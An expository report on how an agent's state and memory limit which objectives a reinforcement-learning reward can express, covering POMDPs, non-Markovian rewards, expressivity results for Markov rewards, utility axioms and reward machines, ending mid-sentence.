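# How an agent's state and memory limit what it can want

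## States, observations, histories and objectives

In reinforcement learning and decision theory, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses an action in response. Thermostats, warehouse robots and language models that run software tools are all agents in this sense. An agent acts on a summary of what has happened to it, called the agent state. This might be the latest sensor reading, a window of recent readings, an estimate of what the world is currently like, or a file of notes. The choice of agent state limits which objectives the agent can keep track of and which it can bring about. A similar choice by the designer limits which objectives anyone can write down for the agent.

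*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) gives the example of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours. If the robot's agent state holds only the current camera image, the robot cannot tell whether the patient took the last pill ten minutes or ten hours ago, unless the image happens to show it.

### The loop and the history

The standard model comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment changes in response and produces the next observation, $o_{t+1}$. The history is the whole sequence so far:

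$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Some authors, among them Ahilan (2023), in *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning*, include past rewards in the history as well.

Behind the observations lies the environment state $s_t$, a full description of the world at one moment. "Full" has a precise meaning here: together with the next action, the description must be enough to fix the probabilities of what follows. This is the Markov property:

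$$P(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \ldots, s_t, a_t) \text{ for every state } s'$$

The left side uses only the present, while the right side uses the entire past. Where the two are equal, the past adds nothing to a prediction once the present is known. The usual example is chess, where the board position is all a player needs against an opponent whose way of playing does not change, according to *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008). Strictly, the player also needs a few facts that the board does not show, such as whether the king has moved, because the right to castle depends on it. Chess programs store those facts alongside the board position, and adding missing facts to the state also works for many objectives.

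### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, or MDP, has five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent sees the environment state directly. The reward is a number that scores each step. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, $r(s, a)$, or on the current transition, $r(s, a, s')$.

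The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which it picks actions, either outright or with certain probabilities. The agent's task is to find a policy that makes the expected return as large as possible, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards from now on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and gives more weight to early ones. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a single reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

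Every MDP of this kind has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and always picks the same action there, so the agent gains nothing by remembering the past. Memory can help when the observation shows less than the environment state, or when the reward depends on past events that the state leaves out.

### Partial observability and the agent state

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models an agent that does not observe the environment's state directly. The state transitions still have the Markov property, but the agent receives only an observation $o_t$, which may be incomplete or noisy. Murphy gives the example of a robot in a maze whose camera shows a door. Many places in the maze have a similar-looking door, and each place may call for a different action.

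The sequence of observations generally lacks the Markov property even though the sequence of environment states has it, so earlier observations can help. The agent carries forward what it needs in its agent state $z_t$, which is some function of the history:

$$z_t = f(h_t)$$

In practice the agent rarely recomputes its summary from the full history. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) defines the summary through an update rule, $z_{t+1} = \phi(z_t, o_{t+1}, a_t)$, which combines the old summary with the latest action and the observation that follows it. The policy then chooses actions from the summary alone, as $\pi(a \mid z_t)$.

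Designers can choose $f$ in many ways. If $f$ returns only the current observation, the policy is memoryless. If it returns the last $k$ observations and actions, the agent has an observation window. It can also return the whole history, which grows without limit, or a belief state, which is the probability distribution over environment states given the history.

One consequence holds whatever the choice, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) states it in terms of memory: two histories that leave the agent with the same memory and the same goal lead to the same action probabilities. If a pill given ten minutes ago and a pill given ten hours ago produce the same $z$, the care robot must choose its actions with the same probabilities for both patients. Neither more training nor a more sophisticated $\pi$ can change this, because $\pi$ doesn't receive the information that distinguishes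 the two cases.

An agent can also miss information before it has a chance to store it. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) describes a bounded agent by its possible internal states, its policy, and a fixed mapping from the signals in the environment to those that reach the agent. A robot's camera, which the designer chooses, is one such mapping.

### Three things called "state"

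Textbooks often use the same symbol, $s$, for the observation, the environment state and the agent state. Murphy explains that this is legitimate in an MDP, where the three coincide. Elsewhere it causes confusion. It also obscures the description on which the designer writes the reward, which can differ from all three. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) allows for this difference by giving the designer a separate stream of observations, which may contain more than the agent's. "State" can thus mean the environment state $s$, the agent state $z$, or the designer's description.

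*Restraining bolts for Reinforcement Learning agents* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which all three differ. A service robot brings drinks and snacks to guests at a party. The environment state includes everything relevant about the party, such as each guest's age and what each has been given. The robot's own state covers only its position and the locations of objects and people. It cannot recognise individuals or remember who received what. If rewarded for each delivery, the robot learns to carry one item to any person by the shortest path.

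The designers have a stricter objective: exactly one drink and one snack for every person, and no alcohol for minors. They define it using a separate set of features, namely each guest's identity, age and items received. A module called a restraining bolt, after the device that controls droids in *Star Wars*, monitors those features and gives extra reward when the robot's conduct satisfies the rule. The robot receives only one additional variable, which encodes progress toward satisfying the rule, and never the features themselves. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that, with this variable added, ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot's own features can find an optimal policy. In their simulation the guests sit at tables in known positions, so the robot can presumably identify guests by location.

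### The coffee robot

An even simpler robot shows why it matters what a state records. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2020) consider a robot that should earn a reward for bringing coffee only if someone requested it earlier and has not yet been served. Suppose first that the state records only current requests and deliveries.

On one morning, a request arrives at step 1, and the robot brews at step 2 and delivers at step 3, when the request is no longer current. This delivery should get a reward of 1. On another morning, the robot brews and delivers at the same steps, but no request ever arrives, so the delivery should get 0. At step 3, the state (no current request) and the action (deliver) are the same on both mornings. A function $r(s, a)$ has only one value for that pair, so it cannot express this objective with this state.

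Now add a variable $u$ that becomes 1 when a request arrives, returns to 0 when the robot delivers, and otherwise stays as it was. The reward is then easy to write:

$$r\big((s, u), a\big) = 1 \text{ if } u = 1 \text{ and } a = \text{deliver, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The objective has not changed, and a single bit has made it simple.

The smaller state may still accurately describe how the world changes. If requests arrive at random, regardless of what happened before, it may predict the next state as well as the full history does. It can therefore have the Markov property and still lack information that the reward depends on. A reward that depends on earlier events the current state does not record is a history-dependent reward, which much of the literature calls non-Markovian. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces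 (Preliminary Version)*, define it formally as a function that assigns a number to every finite sequence of states and actions. Their other examples include closing a door after opening it and entering a restricted area only after getting permission.

Such rewards remain a standard test case. In a grid task from *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), the agent must visit a coffee machine at cell (3, 6) and then an office at cell (4, 4). The step down from (4, 5) into the office earns 1 if the agent has been to the machine and 0 if it has not, so the reward depends on more than the agent's position and last move.

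The repair, known as state augmentation, is to add a record of past events to the state so that a history-dependent reward becomes Markov. Brafman and colleagues explain that the enlarged model rewards the same behaviour as the original. Gaon and Brafman say that such an enlargement is always possible except in pathological cases. The harder part is finding a suitable record. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) observed that people often struggle to design by hand a state with the right amount of history. They gave an algorithm that builds one automatically from a description of the desired behaviour in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen.

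### Four questions about an objective

Adding $u$ to the designer's description makes the coffee objective expressible, but it does not put $u$ into the robot's agent state or guarantee that the robot will learn to use it. Whether an agent can want something therefore divides into four questions.

| | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Express | Can a reward on this state pay for exactly the intended behaviour? | For coffee on request, yes if the state includes $u$, and no if it shows only current requests. |
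| Tell | Does the agent state show how the objective is faring? | The party robot cannot tell whether a guest has already had a snack. |
| Pursue | Does some policy on the agent state achieve the objective? | A coffee robot with $u$ in its agent state can deliver when $u = 1$ and wait when $u = 0$. |
| Acquire | Would training instil the objective? | A coffee robot trained without $u$ may learn to make coffee always or never. |

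The example for "acquire" comes from Gaon and Brafman, who say that the outcome depends on how often people request coffee and how costly it is to make. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose an order is open on a fraction $p$ of the occasions when the robot could deliver, a welcome cup earns 1, and every cup costs $c$ to make. A learner that cannot tell whether an order is open gets an average payoff of $p - c$ for making coffee. With $p = 0.3$ and $c = 0.1$ it learns to make coffee every time, and with $c = 0.5$ it learns never to make any, neither of which the designer intended. Holding $p$ fixed is a simplification, since a robot that delivers constantly also clears orders sooner.

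A memoryless policy can sometimes achieve an objective that no Markov reward on the agent's state can express. In one of Gaon and Brafman's experiments, a robot on a five-by-five grid earns a reward for picking a fruit if its previous two actions were moves to the right. The robot's state includes its position, the locations of fruits and stains, and any fruit it carries, but not its last two actions, so no Markov reward on that state can express the objective. A memoryless policy can still earn the reward at least some of the time. Where there is room, the robot can start two cells to the left of a fruit, move right until it stands on the fruit, and pick it. Gaon and Brafman note that a learner without memory can succeed when a good sequence of actions never requires acting differently in the same state, although their further tests suggested that this becomes much less likely in larger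 domains.

The standard learning algorithms found no policy that earned this reward in 25 million training steps, even though one existed. Whether an agent can pursue an objective is therefore a separate question from whether it can acquire that objective through training.

Gaon and Brafman also ran a version in which such luck was impossible. The agent repeatedly chooses among several levers and gets a reward only after pulling lever 1 four times in a row and then lever 3. There is only one state, so a memoryless policy that always picks the same action in the same state pulls one lever forever and earns nothing.

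In this report, what an agent "wants" is an objective that explains and guides its behaviour, so that a different objective would have led to different actions. The term does not imply that the agent feels anything. The reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton takes a similar view of goals in a 2016 post, which Matuschak reports in *Rich Sutton*. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Sutton holds that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way is useful for understanding what it does, so even a thermostat may have one.

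Sutton also proposed the reward hypothesis, in 2004. As Bowling and colleagues quote it, the hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward that the agent receives. Whether this holds in a case like the coffee robot depends on whether the reward can be a function of the agent's history or only of the current state.

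## Objectives that no reward on the current state can express

The coffee robot's objective could not be written as a Markov reward because the robot's state was missing a single bit. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies how general this problem is. In its setup, a designer, Alice, has a task in mind and conveys it to a learner, Bob, by writing a reward for Bob to maximise. Alice may know the environment far better than Bob does. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor are given, so Alice chooses only the reward, which must be Markov.

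### Three kinds of task

Whether a reward can express a task depends on what counts as a task. Abel and colleagues use three definitions:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Alice sorts all deterministic memoryless policies, which always pick the same action in the same state, into good ones and bad ones.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice ranks policies against each other and may leave some pairs unranked.
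- **An ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. An example is to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least a subgoal in under twenty.

A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if every good policy has a higher expected return from the start state than every bad one. A stricter standard also requires all the good policies to have the same expected return. For the two orderings, the returns must follow Alice's ranking.

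A simpler definition would identify a task with one desired policy. Almost every task would then be expressible, since Alice could give a reward of 1 for each action the policy would take and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, confirm that some Markov reward makes any given deterministic memoryless policy optimal. They consider this definition too weak because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies a learner might end up with.

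Abel and colleagues prove that each of their three kinds of task includes cases that no Markov reward can express.

### A different action in each state

Their main counterexample needs only two states, $s_0$ and $s_1$, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Suppose the agent starts in $s_0$ and alternates between the states whatever it does. Alice wants it to take a different action in each state, but doesn't mind which action goes with which state. Let $\pi_{12}$ be the policy that takes $a_1$ in $s_0$ and $a_2$ in $s_1$, and name the other three policies likewise. Alice accepts $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ and rejects $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$.

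The agent is in $s_0$ at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and in $s_1$ at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. The total discounted weight of the visits to each state is therefore

$$\alpha = 1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}, \qquad \beta = \gamma + \gamma^3 + \cdots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

and the return of each policy is

$$V_{ij} = \alpha\, r(s_0, a_i) + \beta\, r(s_1, a_j)$$

Adding the returns of the two acceptable policies gives

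$$V_{12} + V_{21} = \alpha\,[r(s_0,a_1) + r(s_0,a_2)] + \beta\,[r(s_1,a_1) + r(s_1,a_2)] = V_{11} + V_{22}$$

If both acceptable policies beat both rejected ones, the left side would be larger than the right. But the two sides are always equal, so no Markov reward can express the task.

For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose Alice gives a reward of 1 for $a_1$ in $s_0$, 1 for $a_2$ in $s_1$, and 0 otherwise. Then $\pi_{12}$ has a return of 10, but $\pi_{21}$ has a return of 0, which is lower than that of either rejected policy, $\pi_{11}$ (about 5.26) or $\pi_{22}$ (about 4.74).

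The two standards give different results when Alice accepts every policy except $\pi_{22}$. If the three good policies must tie, then by the same equation, $V_{22} = V_{12} + V_{21} - V_{11}$, the bad policy must tie with them too. If the good policies only have to beat the bad one, Alice can assign a reward of 1 to $a_1$ and 0 to $a_2$ in both states. The good policies then have values of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and the bad one has a value of 0.

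Changing the discount factor or the transitions between states does not help with the original task. Abel and colleagues give a reason that applies to tasks of any size. If a memoryless policy is not optimal, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that does at least as well from every state and better from at least one. A series of such changes leads from any acceptable policy to an optimal one, and every policy along the way must also be acceptable because its return from the start state is no lower than the first policy's. One-state changes also link any two optimal policies, since swapping one optimal action for another keeps a policy optimal. The acceptable policies must therefore form a connected set, in which one-state changes lead from any member to any other without leaving the set. Here $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ differ in both states, and Alice rejects the two policies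 that lie between them.

The problem goes away if the state also records the previous action, $u$. The reward can then be 1 when the current action differs from $u$ and 0 otherwise, with no reward on the first step. Both acceptable policies earn 1 on every step after the first, for a discounted total of $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 9$, and both rejected policies earn 0.

Only the reward needs this record. Like the fruit-picking robot, the agent can succeed without memory, because $\pi_{12}$ looks only at the current state.

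### Always moving in the same direction

In Abel and colleagues' second example, a robot moves on a grid, and its state is its position, $(x, y)$. Alice wants it to pick a direction and keep to it, so the acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down.

Suppose the robot might start in any cell. If all four policies tie for best, then every direction is a best action in every cell, so a policy that keeps turning is just as good. The set of four policies also fails under the looser standard, because it is not connected. For example, changing "right" to "up" in a single cell produces a policy that Alice rejects.

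The case is less clear-cut if the robot always starts in the centre. Its direction can then be inferred from its position, since a straight walker to the right of the centre must be moving right. Alice can give a reward of 1 for each outward move along the four straight paths from the centre, including pushes against the wall at the end, and 0 for any other move. Every straight walk then gets more reward than any walk that turns. The four policies still do not beat all others, but only because of cells that the robot never visits. A policy that moves right along the centre row and up everywhere else produces the same walk as "always right", so the two must get the same reward.

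Wherever the robot starts, adding the direction of its previous move, $d$, to the state makes the intended behaviour easy to reward:

$$r\big((x, y, d), a\big) = 1 \text{ if } a = d \text{ or there was no previous move, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

A straight walk earns 1 at every step, and each turn costs 1.

### A preference about a state the agent never reaches

Another of Abel and colleagues' counterexamples has a different cause. It again has two states and two actions, but an agent that takes $a_2$ in $s_0$ never reaches $s_1$. Alice accepts only $\pi_{21}$, which takes $a_2$ in $s_0$ and would take $a_1$ in $s_1$. No reward can make $\pi_{21}$ better than $\pi_{22}$, because the two policies differ only in $s_1$, which neither ever visits.

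Memory does not help, because the two policies produce identical histories, so even a reward on the entire history gives them the same return. Bowling and colleagues rule out such preferences by assuming that any preference between policies comes from a preference between the histories the policies produce.

Alice might still have a good reason to care about $s_1$, for instance if someone could move the robot there. She can account for this by including that possibility in the environment. If the agent sometimes starts in $s_1$, the two policies behave differently, and rewarding each action that $\pi_{21}$ would take makes $\pi_{21}$ the better policy. This approach doesn't work for the two-state alternation task, which Abel and colleagues note remains inexpressible even when the comparison covers every starting state.

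### Testing a task and counting failures

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a Markov reward can express a given task. For each policy, one can calculate $\rho(s, a)$, the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's return is then

$$V = \sum_{s,a} \rho(s, a)\, r(s, a)$$

This is linear in the unknown rewards, so Alice's requirements become a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming then finds the rewards that give the largest margin between good and bad policies. If the margin is positive, those rewards express the task. Otherwise, no Markov reward does. For a set of acceptable policies, the connectedness argument means the program needs to compare them only with the bad policies that are one change away.

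The test takes polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. But the input can be enormous, because an ordering may have to rank every deterministic policy, and an environment with 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion of them.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies, drawing 200 sets for each data point. They varied six features of the environment or the task. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transition probabilities. In nearly every condition, some sets were inexpressible. More sets were expressible under the looser standard than under the one that required a tie.

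The clearest trend was that the share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The researchers controlled this "spread" by taking a reference policy and flipping a weighted coin in each state to decide whether to replace its action with a random one. The connectedness argument explains the trend. Two acceptable policies that differ in several states need intermediate policies in the set to link them, and a scattered set is unlikely to contain those.

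Abel and colleagues caution that such trends probably depend on the environments they chose. The experiment is also weak evidence of how often designers meet the problem in practice, since people seldom want a random collection of policies. But it does show that inexpressible tasks exist beyond a few specially built examples.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a learner with a reward produced by the test. The learner moved around a small grid with a goal and a fire, and its moves slipped sideways 35% of the time. Alice accepted two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. With the test's reward, the learner quickly found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour.

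### The axioms behind a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues look for the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express a preference. They begin with preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, and write $A \succsim B$ when $A$ is at least as good as $B$ and $A \sim B$ when the two are equally good. One policy is better than another if it produces the preferred distribution of histories at every length beyond some point.

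Four of their five conditions are the classic axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- **Completeness.** For any $A$ and $B$, either $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both.
- **Transitivity.** If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
- **Independence.** Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred: $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1.
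- **Continuity.** If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle option: $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$ for some $p$.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when there is a utility function $u$ such that the preferred option always has the higher expected utility. Here $u$ assigns a number to each history.

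The four axioms are enough to guarantee a reward of some kind. Let $t$ be a transition, which here means one observation and the action that follows it, and let $h \cdot t$ be the history $h$ with $t$ added at the end. The reward can simply be the resulting change in utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

When the rewards are summed over a whole history, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one. Maximising this reward therefore maximises expected utility.

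The drawback is that $r(t; h)$ may depend on everything in $h$. The reward for bringing coffee on request needs only one bit about $h$, but if a patrol robot should never repeat a route, its reward depends on every earlier route. Bowling and colleagues point out that, in general, a bounded agent and a bounded observer may both be unable to compute such a reward, because it requires complete memory of the history.

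Their fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, removes this dependence. Take two possible futures, $A$ and $B$, and put the same transition $t$ in front of both. The axiom requires that this multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on $t$. In terms of utility:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

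A preference relation contains no utilities, so the formal axiom expresses the same idea through gambles:

$$\frac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{\gamma(t)+1}(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{\gamma(t)+1}A$$

When $\gamma(t) = 1$, both sides are fair coin tosses between $A$ and $B$. They differ only in which future comes after $t$, and the axiom requires indifference to that.

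Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when its utility has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is a Markov reward. One direction of the proof is short. Give the empty history a utility of 0 and substitute it for $B$ in the utility equation above. The result is $u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$, and $u(t)$ serves as the reward. Applying the formula repeatedly gives a discounted sum of rewards in which the discount can vary from step to step.

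The two-state task violates the fifth axiom. If the agent takes $a_1$ in $s_0$, it should prefer $a_2$ in $s_1$, but if it takes $a_2$ in $s_0$, it should prefer $a_1$ in $s_1$. The earlier action reverses the preference between the same two futures, but a factor between 0 and 1 can only shrink or erase a preference.

The coffee robot example fails for a slightly different reason. Without a request, delivering and waiting are equally good, so the difference between them is 0. After a request the difference should be 1, but multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0.

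### Preferences that ignore the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had earlier added a more intuitive axiom to the same four. They call it memorylessness. If a trajectory $\tau$ ends in state $s$, and $L$ and $M$ are two uncertain futures that start from $s$, then

$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \quad \text{exactly when} \quad L \succsim M$$

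Memorylessness means that the past never affects which future is better. In the paper's running example, an agent passes through one of two states on its way to a third, $s_2$, and then chooses between two endings. Under the four classic axioms alone, it could prefer one ending after the first route and the other after the second. Memorylessness rules out such preferences, because the agent would need to know which route it took to choose at $s_2$.

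Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms exactly when their utility has the form $u(t \cdot \tau) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau)$, with a positive multiplier $m(t)$ for each transition. Two numbers per transition are therefore enough to compute the utility of any trajectory. The multiplier may exceed 1, which gives more weight to everything after that transition. Bowling and colleagues show that their fifth axiom becomes equivalent to memorylessness if their discount $\gamma(t)$ may also exceed 1. To get the ordinary undiscounted sum of rewards, where every multiplier is 1, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity.

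They defend memorylessness by analogy with prediction. If the present state contains everything needed to predict the future, it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. The coffee robot's smaller state is a counterexample, because it could have the Markov property and still lack the bit that the reward needed. Memorylessness is therefore better understood as a test of whether a state suits an objective than as a requirement of rationality.

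### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate examine three classes of objective that designers often care about. They count a reward as expressing an objective only if it ranks all policies as the objective does, including policies that choose actions at random.

In a multi-objective task, an agent has several reward functions and some rule for combining their expected returns. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, this excludes:

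- giving one reward absolute priority over another
- maximising whichever expected return is lowest
- counting how many rewards reach a threshold
- maximising one reward while keeping another above a minimum.

A risk-averse agent may prefer a certain payoff of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model such caution by applying a concave function to the payoff, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate ask whether a designer could capture this caution with a new reward whose return is a concave function of the old return along every trajectory. They prove that if two Markov rewards rank all trajectories the same way and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. This result rules out the standard risk-averse functions (exponential,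 power, logarithmic and quadratic).

Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned, which the state might not record. This fits the exception Skalse and Abate make for environments that branch like a tree, with only one path to each state. In these environments, the state determines the whole past, so a designer can choose a new reward that transforms the returns in any way they like.

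The third class is modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, an agent might be required to stay able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever goes back. In any one environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the rest. But no single Markov reward expresses a modal task in every environment, unless the task depends only trivially on what is possible.

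Abel and colleagues found a similar limit using two environments in which the same actions have opposite effects. A reward on states could express a certain task in either environment alone, but no single reward on states worked in both. The missing information is how the environment works, and a record of past events does not automatically supply it.

### Whether a larger state removes the limit

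One could reply that all these results show the limits of a particular state, not of reward itself, and much of the evidence supports this. Abel and colleagues deliberately held the state fixed. A later summary, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2022), describes their test as a way to identify when a state representation may be insufficient for a task. According to Bowling and colleagues, the follow-up *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) showed that a simple procedure for constructing a new state resolves the two-state counterexample.

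If a preference satisfies the four classic axioms, some reward on the full history expresses it, so a state that contains the full history is always enough in principle. But such a state is a poor basis for learning, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and an agent that treats each history as a separate state never visits the same state twice.

Smaller additions to the state make particular tasks expressible, but other tasks defined on the enlarged state are still inexpressible. For example, if Alice accepts exactly two policies and they differ in two or more states, the set of accepted policies is not connected, no matter how much each state records.

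Other objectives violate the classic axioms themselves, so no single-number reward can express them, even if the state includes the full history. In "Safety First", an example from *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. Suppose we assign utilities so that one safe option is worth 1 more than another, and the disaster is worth a million less than the poorer option. A gamble that gives the better option except for a one-in-two-million chance of disaster still has a higher expected utility than the poorer option. With a larger penalty, the same problem occurs at a smaller chance of disaster. The preference therefore violates the continuity axiom.

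This preference can still be memoryless. Shakerinava and colleagues keep the memorylessness axiom but drop continuity, and obtain rewards that are lists of numbers in order of priority. For Safety First, the agent compares the probability of staying safe and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. In an environment with finitely many deterministic policies, a large enough penalty would rank those policies the same way, but to set it the designer would have to know the smallest difference in risk between them.

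Maximising the lowest of several expected returns is another objective that no reward on histories can express. Suppose one history gives 1 unit of the first reward and none of the second, and another history gives the opposite. The lowest return is 0 for each history on its own, but an even chance of the two has an expected return of 0.5 on both rewards, so this objective ranks the gamble above either of its outcomes. Expected utility never ranks a gamble above its best outcome.

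Whether a reward on the current state can express risk aversion depends on the form the risk aversion takes. A concave function of the total payoff satisfies the classic axioms, because it gives each history a fixed utility, and adding a running total to the state can make it expressible. A penalty on the variance of the payoff is more complicated. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between another 0 and 1. If the penalty is large, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so it must remember the first payoff. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to their fifth axiom and solve it by adding that payoff to the state.

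This makes the best policy expressible, but still not the complete ranking, because the ranking violates independence. If the penalty is four times the variance, an even chance of 0 or 1 scores $0.5 - 4 \times 0.25 = -0.5$, which is worse than receiving either payoff for certain.

Some researchers see this second group of objectives as the more serious challenge to the reward hypothesis. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that having several biological drives, such as hunger and thirst, does not refute the hypothesis, because a fixed function can combine the drives into one number and the state can capture changes in their relative importance. The difficulty, on this account, is that each drive sets a minimum to be met. The paper also cites a 2022 proof by Miura that Markov rewards made of several numbers can express strictly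 more than single-number rewards. Bowling and colleagues accept the proof but note that the extra expressive power requires violating at least one of their axioms. Anyone who thinks a coherent goal must satisfy those axioms can therefore keep the hypothesis.

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat a reward as notation for a preference between policies. They can then compare notations by what each can express and how easy it is to compute with. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, an efficient family of methods that build long-term values from one-step calculations. Abel and Ho list constrained, risk-sensitive and priority-ordered objectives as more expressive than Markov rewards, along with temporal logic, which can refer to the order of events. They leave open which axioms a goal should satisfy.

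## How much memory an objective needs

Adding a record of past events to the state makes it possible to express many objectives that depend on history. The coffee robot needed only one bit, but a state that holds the full history is too large to learn from. How much an agent or designer must record depends on the objective, and can often be calculated exactly.

### Reward machines

A common way to build the record is with a reward machine, a type of finite automaton. It has a fixed set of nodes, each standing for a stage of the task. A labelling function turns each transition in the environment into an event, such as "entered A". The current node and the event determine the next node and the reward.

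Suppose a robot on a grid should visit cell A and then cell B without ever entering cell C, and the episode ends when it succeeds or fails. Four nodes are enough:

| Current node | Robot enters A | Robot enters B | Robot enters C | Any other move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$: A not yet visited | go to $u_1$ | stay | go to "failed" | stay |
| $u_1$: A visited | stay | go to "done", reward 1 | go to "failed" | stay |
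| Done | – | – | – | – |
| Failed | – | – | – | – |

If the robot enters B, then A, then B again, the first visit to B changes nothing, the visit to A moves the machine to $u_1$, and the second visit to B earns 1. The robot may enter B from the same position with the same move both times, but the machine is at a different node each time.

State augmentation joins the current node to the environment state:

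1. The environment starts in $s_0$ and the machine in $u_0$.
2. The agent receives the pair $(s, u)$ and chooses an action $a$.
3. The environment moves to $s'$ with its usual probability, $P(s' \mid s, a)$.
4. The labelling function $L$ produces the event for this transition, and the machine moves to $u' = \delta\big(u, L(s, a, s')\big)$, where $\delta$ is the rule in the table.
5. The agent receives the reward for that entry in the table, and the process continues from $(s', u')$.

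The transition probabilities for pairs are therefore

$$P\big((s', u') \mid (s, u), a\big) = P(s' \mid s, a) \text{ if } u' = \delta\big(u, L(s, a, s')\big), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The next pair and the reward now depend only on the current pair and action, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, prove that every policy for the original problem has a counterpart on the pairs that achieves the same expected value. An agent that observes the environment state can therefore act optimally while remembering only the machine's current node.

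Like the designer, the agent may need the node. If A and B are at opposite ends of a corridor and the robot starts in the middle, it must go one way in $u_0$ and the other way in $u_1$, even from the same cell.

A designer who wants to reward several behaviours can build an automaton for each and add each automaton's current node to the state. Brafman and colleagues prove that if each automaton is as small as possible, their combination is too. Rewarding a new behaviour adds one more component and leaves the others unchanged.

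### Which histories can share a record

Two histories can share a record if no future event would make the difference between them matter. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* gives a precise version of this idea. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ are equivalent if they end in the same environment state and

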